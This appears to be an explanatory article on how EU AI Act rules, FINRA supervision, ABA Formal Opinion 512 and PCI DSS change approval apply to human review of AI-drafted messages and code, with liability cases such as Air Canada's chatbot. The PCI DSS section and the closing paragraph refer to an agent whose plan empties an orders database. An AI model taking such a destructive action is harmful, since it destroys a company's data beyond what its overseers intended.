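Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone systems in this group include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Makers of high-risk systems must enable human overseers to understand a system's limits, notice faults and stay aware of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

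Drafting the payroll email isn't a high-risk use, and writing Terraform for an online shop almost certainly isn't either. AI in critical infrastructure can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component", but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that systems meant only for user assistance or automation don't perform a safety function. By contrast, a system that ranks job applicants could be high-risk even if it delivers the ranking in a conversational email.

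Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone, because the amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

When it applies, the AI Act may not do much about careless approval. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many approvals a reviewer handles. The July amendment also softened a general duty on employers, who previously had to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy and now have to take measures to support its development.

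### Which messages need an AI label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50, on transparency, has required an organisation to label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), professional correspondence and internal messages don't count as published, so the payroll email needs no label under this rule. An AI-written report for investors on a listed company's website needs a label unless the company qualifies for an exception.

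To qualify for the exception, the text must have gone through human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Commission's definition of human review, someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check, a cursory sign-off or a review by another AI system isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if someone then uses AI to make a substantive change, so a press officer who asks AI for a "punchier" version after the expert has approved the text risks losing the exception.

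This would also be a good standard for the payroll email, although the law doesn't require it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

Agents fall under a different part of Article 50. Their makers must design them to tell people that they are dealing with AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The European Commission includes agents that manage correspondence, and gives the example of an email with an AI label at the top. The label isn't necessary if a person has properly reviewed the message and sends it as the main correspondent. The duty still applies if a person could step in but doesn't.

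This gives a company that wants to avoid the label a reason to have an employee press "send" on everything, because recipients tend to think less of senders who they know used AI. The word "properly" should rule out sending messages unread, but an outsider could hardly tell whether the employee had read them.

### Messages to a broker's clients

American brokerage firms already have to supervise the messages their staff send to clients, whether a person or an AI tool drafts them. Their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), included a separate section on generative AI in its annual oversight report of 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA said that using these tools can trigger its rules on supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

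How much review a message needs depends on who receives it. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*, notes that AI output may count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication. A message becomes a retail communication if it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, and a qualified supervisor must generally approve it before use. For ordinary correspondence, firms can choose which messages to review according to risk. Under FINRA's supervision rule, merely opening a message isn't a sufficient review.

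InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports that FINRA also urged firms to log prompts and outputs. A log would help an investigator find out whether an invented promise came from the adviser or the model. FINRA named agents that act without human sign-off as a particular risk. Even so, DLA Piper interprets FINRA's report to mean that FINRA expects some human oversight, modified quality-control testing, or both, so firms may be able to replace part of the human review with tests.

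### Lawyers and Formal Opinion 512

Lawyers have had the most public failures. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The following year the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, which applies existing duties such as competence, confidentiality and supervision to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because the states set the binding rules for lawyers.

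Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, and she may need to check less if her earlier experience with a tool gives her good reason to rely on it. For example, a lawyer who wants summaries of a large set of contracts could first read a small sample herself and compare the tool's summaries with it. If they are accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read the rest.

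An article in the National Law Review calls the advice about experience "precisely the wrong guidance", because suppliers keep changing their models, so a tool that worked last week may not work today. It points out that the ABA itself calls these tools "a rapidly moving target". The objection is clearly right for case citations, since looking up a case takes a minute or two and citing an invented one can harm the client and the lawyer.

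For contract summaries, the ABA's approach is more reasonable, but a sample with no errors is weaker evidence than it seems. A tool that gets 6% of summaries wrong still has about a 5% chance of getting 50 in a row right. A firm that relies on sampling should use a fairly large sample and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

The opinion also allows a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge for the time she spends writing the prompt and reviewing the draft, but not for the time the tool saves her. In the formula's terms, the client gets S and pays for R. This protects clients, but it gives the lawyer little financial reason to use AI unless she charges a fixed fee.

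### Approval for changes to payment systems

Change-approval rules apply to a deployment script whether a person or a model wrote it. A company that takes card payments usually has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card companies enforce through contracts. Before changing a live system covered by the standard, the company must record the reason for the change and its effect on security, get documented approval from an authorised person, test that the change doesn't weaken security, and have a way to return to a secure state if the change fails.

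If the orders database is part of such a system, these rules would stop an agent from encrypting it without approval, but they might not prevent the loss of the orders. The engineer could truthfully write that the change improves security, his manager could approve it, and the tests could pass even if the change emptied the database, because an empty encrypted database is still secure. PCI DSS is meant to protect card data from theft, so the company still needs its own rule about deletions.

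Under the standard, someone other than the author has to do any manual review of custom software. The safer reading is that an engineer who asks a model for code and submits it is the author, so a colleague should review it. Treating the model as the author would let the engineer review the code himself.

### Advice to users and responsibility for mistakes

OpenAI updated its advice to workplace users in September 2026. It tells them to follow their employer's rules first, consult a qualified expert on legal, medical and financial matters, and open the links when ChatGPT cites sources. It also advises them to keep links to the conversations or logs if their employer expects them to disclose AI use. The table compares this advice with the rules above.

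| Rule or advice | Who is responsible | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 exception for published text | The organisation that publishes | Review the substance and accept editorial responsibility |
| FINRA | The brokerage firm | Supervise messages and keep records |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | The lawyer and her supervisors | Verify as much as the tool and task require |
| PCI DSS | The company handling card data | Approve, test and document changes |
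| OpenAI's advice | Mainly the user | Double-check critical facts and ask an expert |

OpenAI's advice is sound and fits most of the rules well, but users still have to decide which work is important and which facts are critical. A manager who doesn't realise that her draft contains a promise won't treat the promise as critical. The advice also doesn't cover how much time to allow for checking or what to do before running a command that deletes something, so an employer has to add those rules itself.

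If a bad message harms a client, the company that sent it will usually have to answer for it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected that argument. The company may try to recover its loss from the AI supplier, but software contracts commonly limit how much the supplier has to pay.

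Inside the company, managers decide who takes the blame. The European Commission treats the employer, not the employee following its instructions, as the party responsible for labelling under Article 50. Employers could apply the same principle to other mistakes. If the engineer approves the plan that deletes the orders, his company should find out how many requests he had that day, whether the approval screen showed the plan, and who decided to leave deletion protection off.
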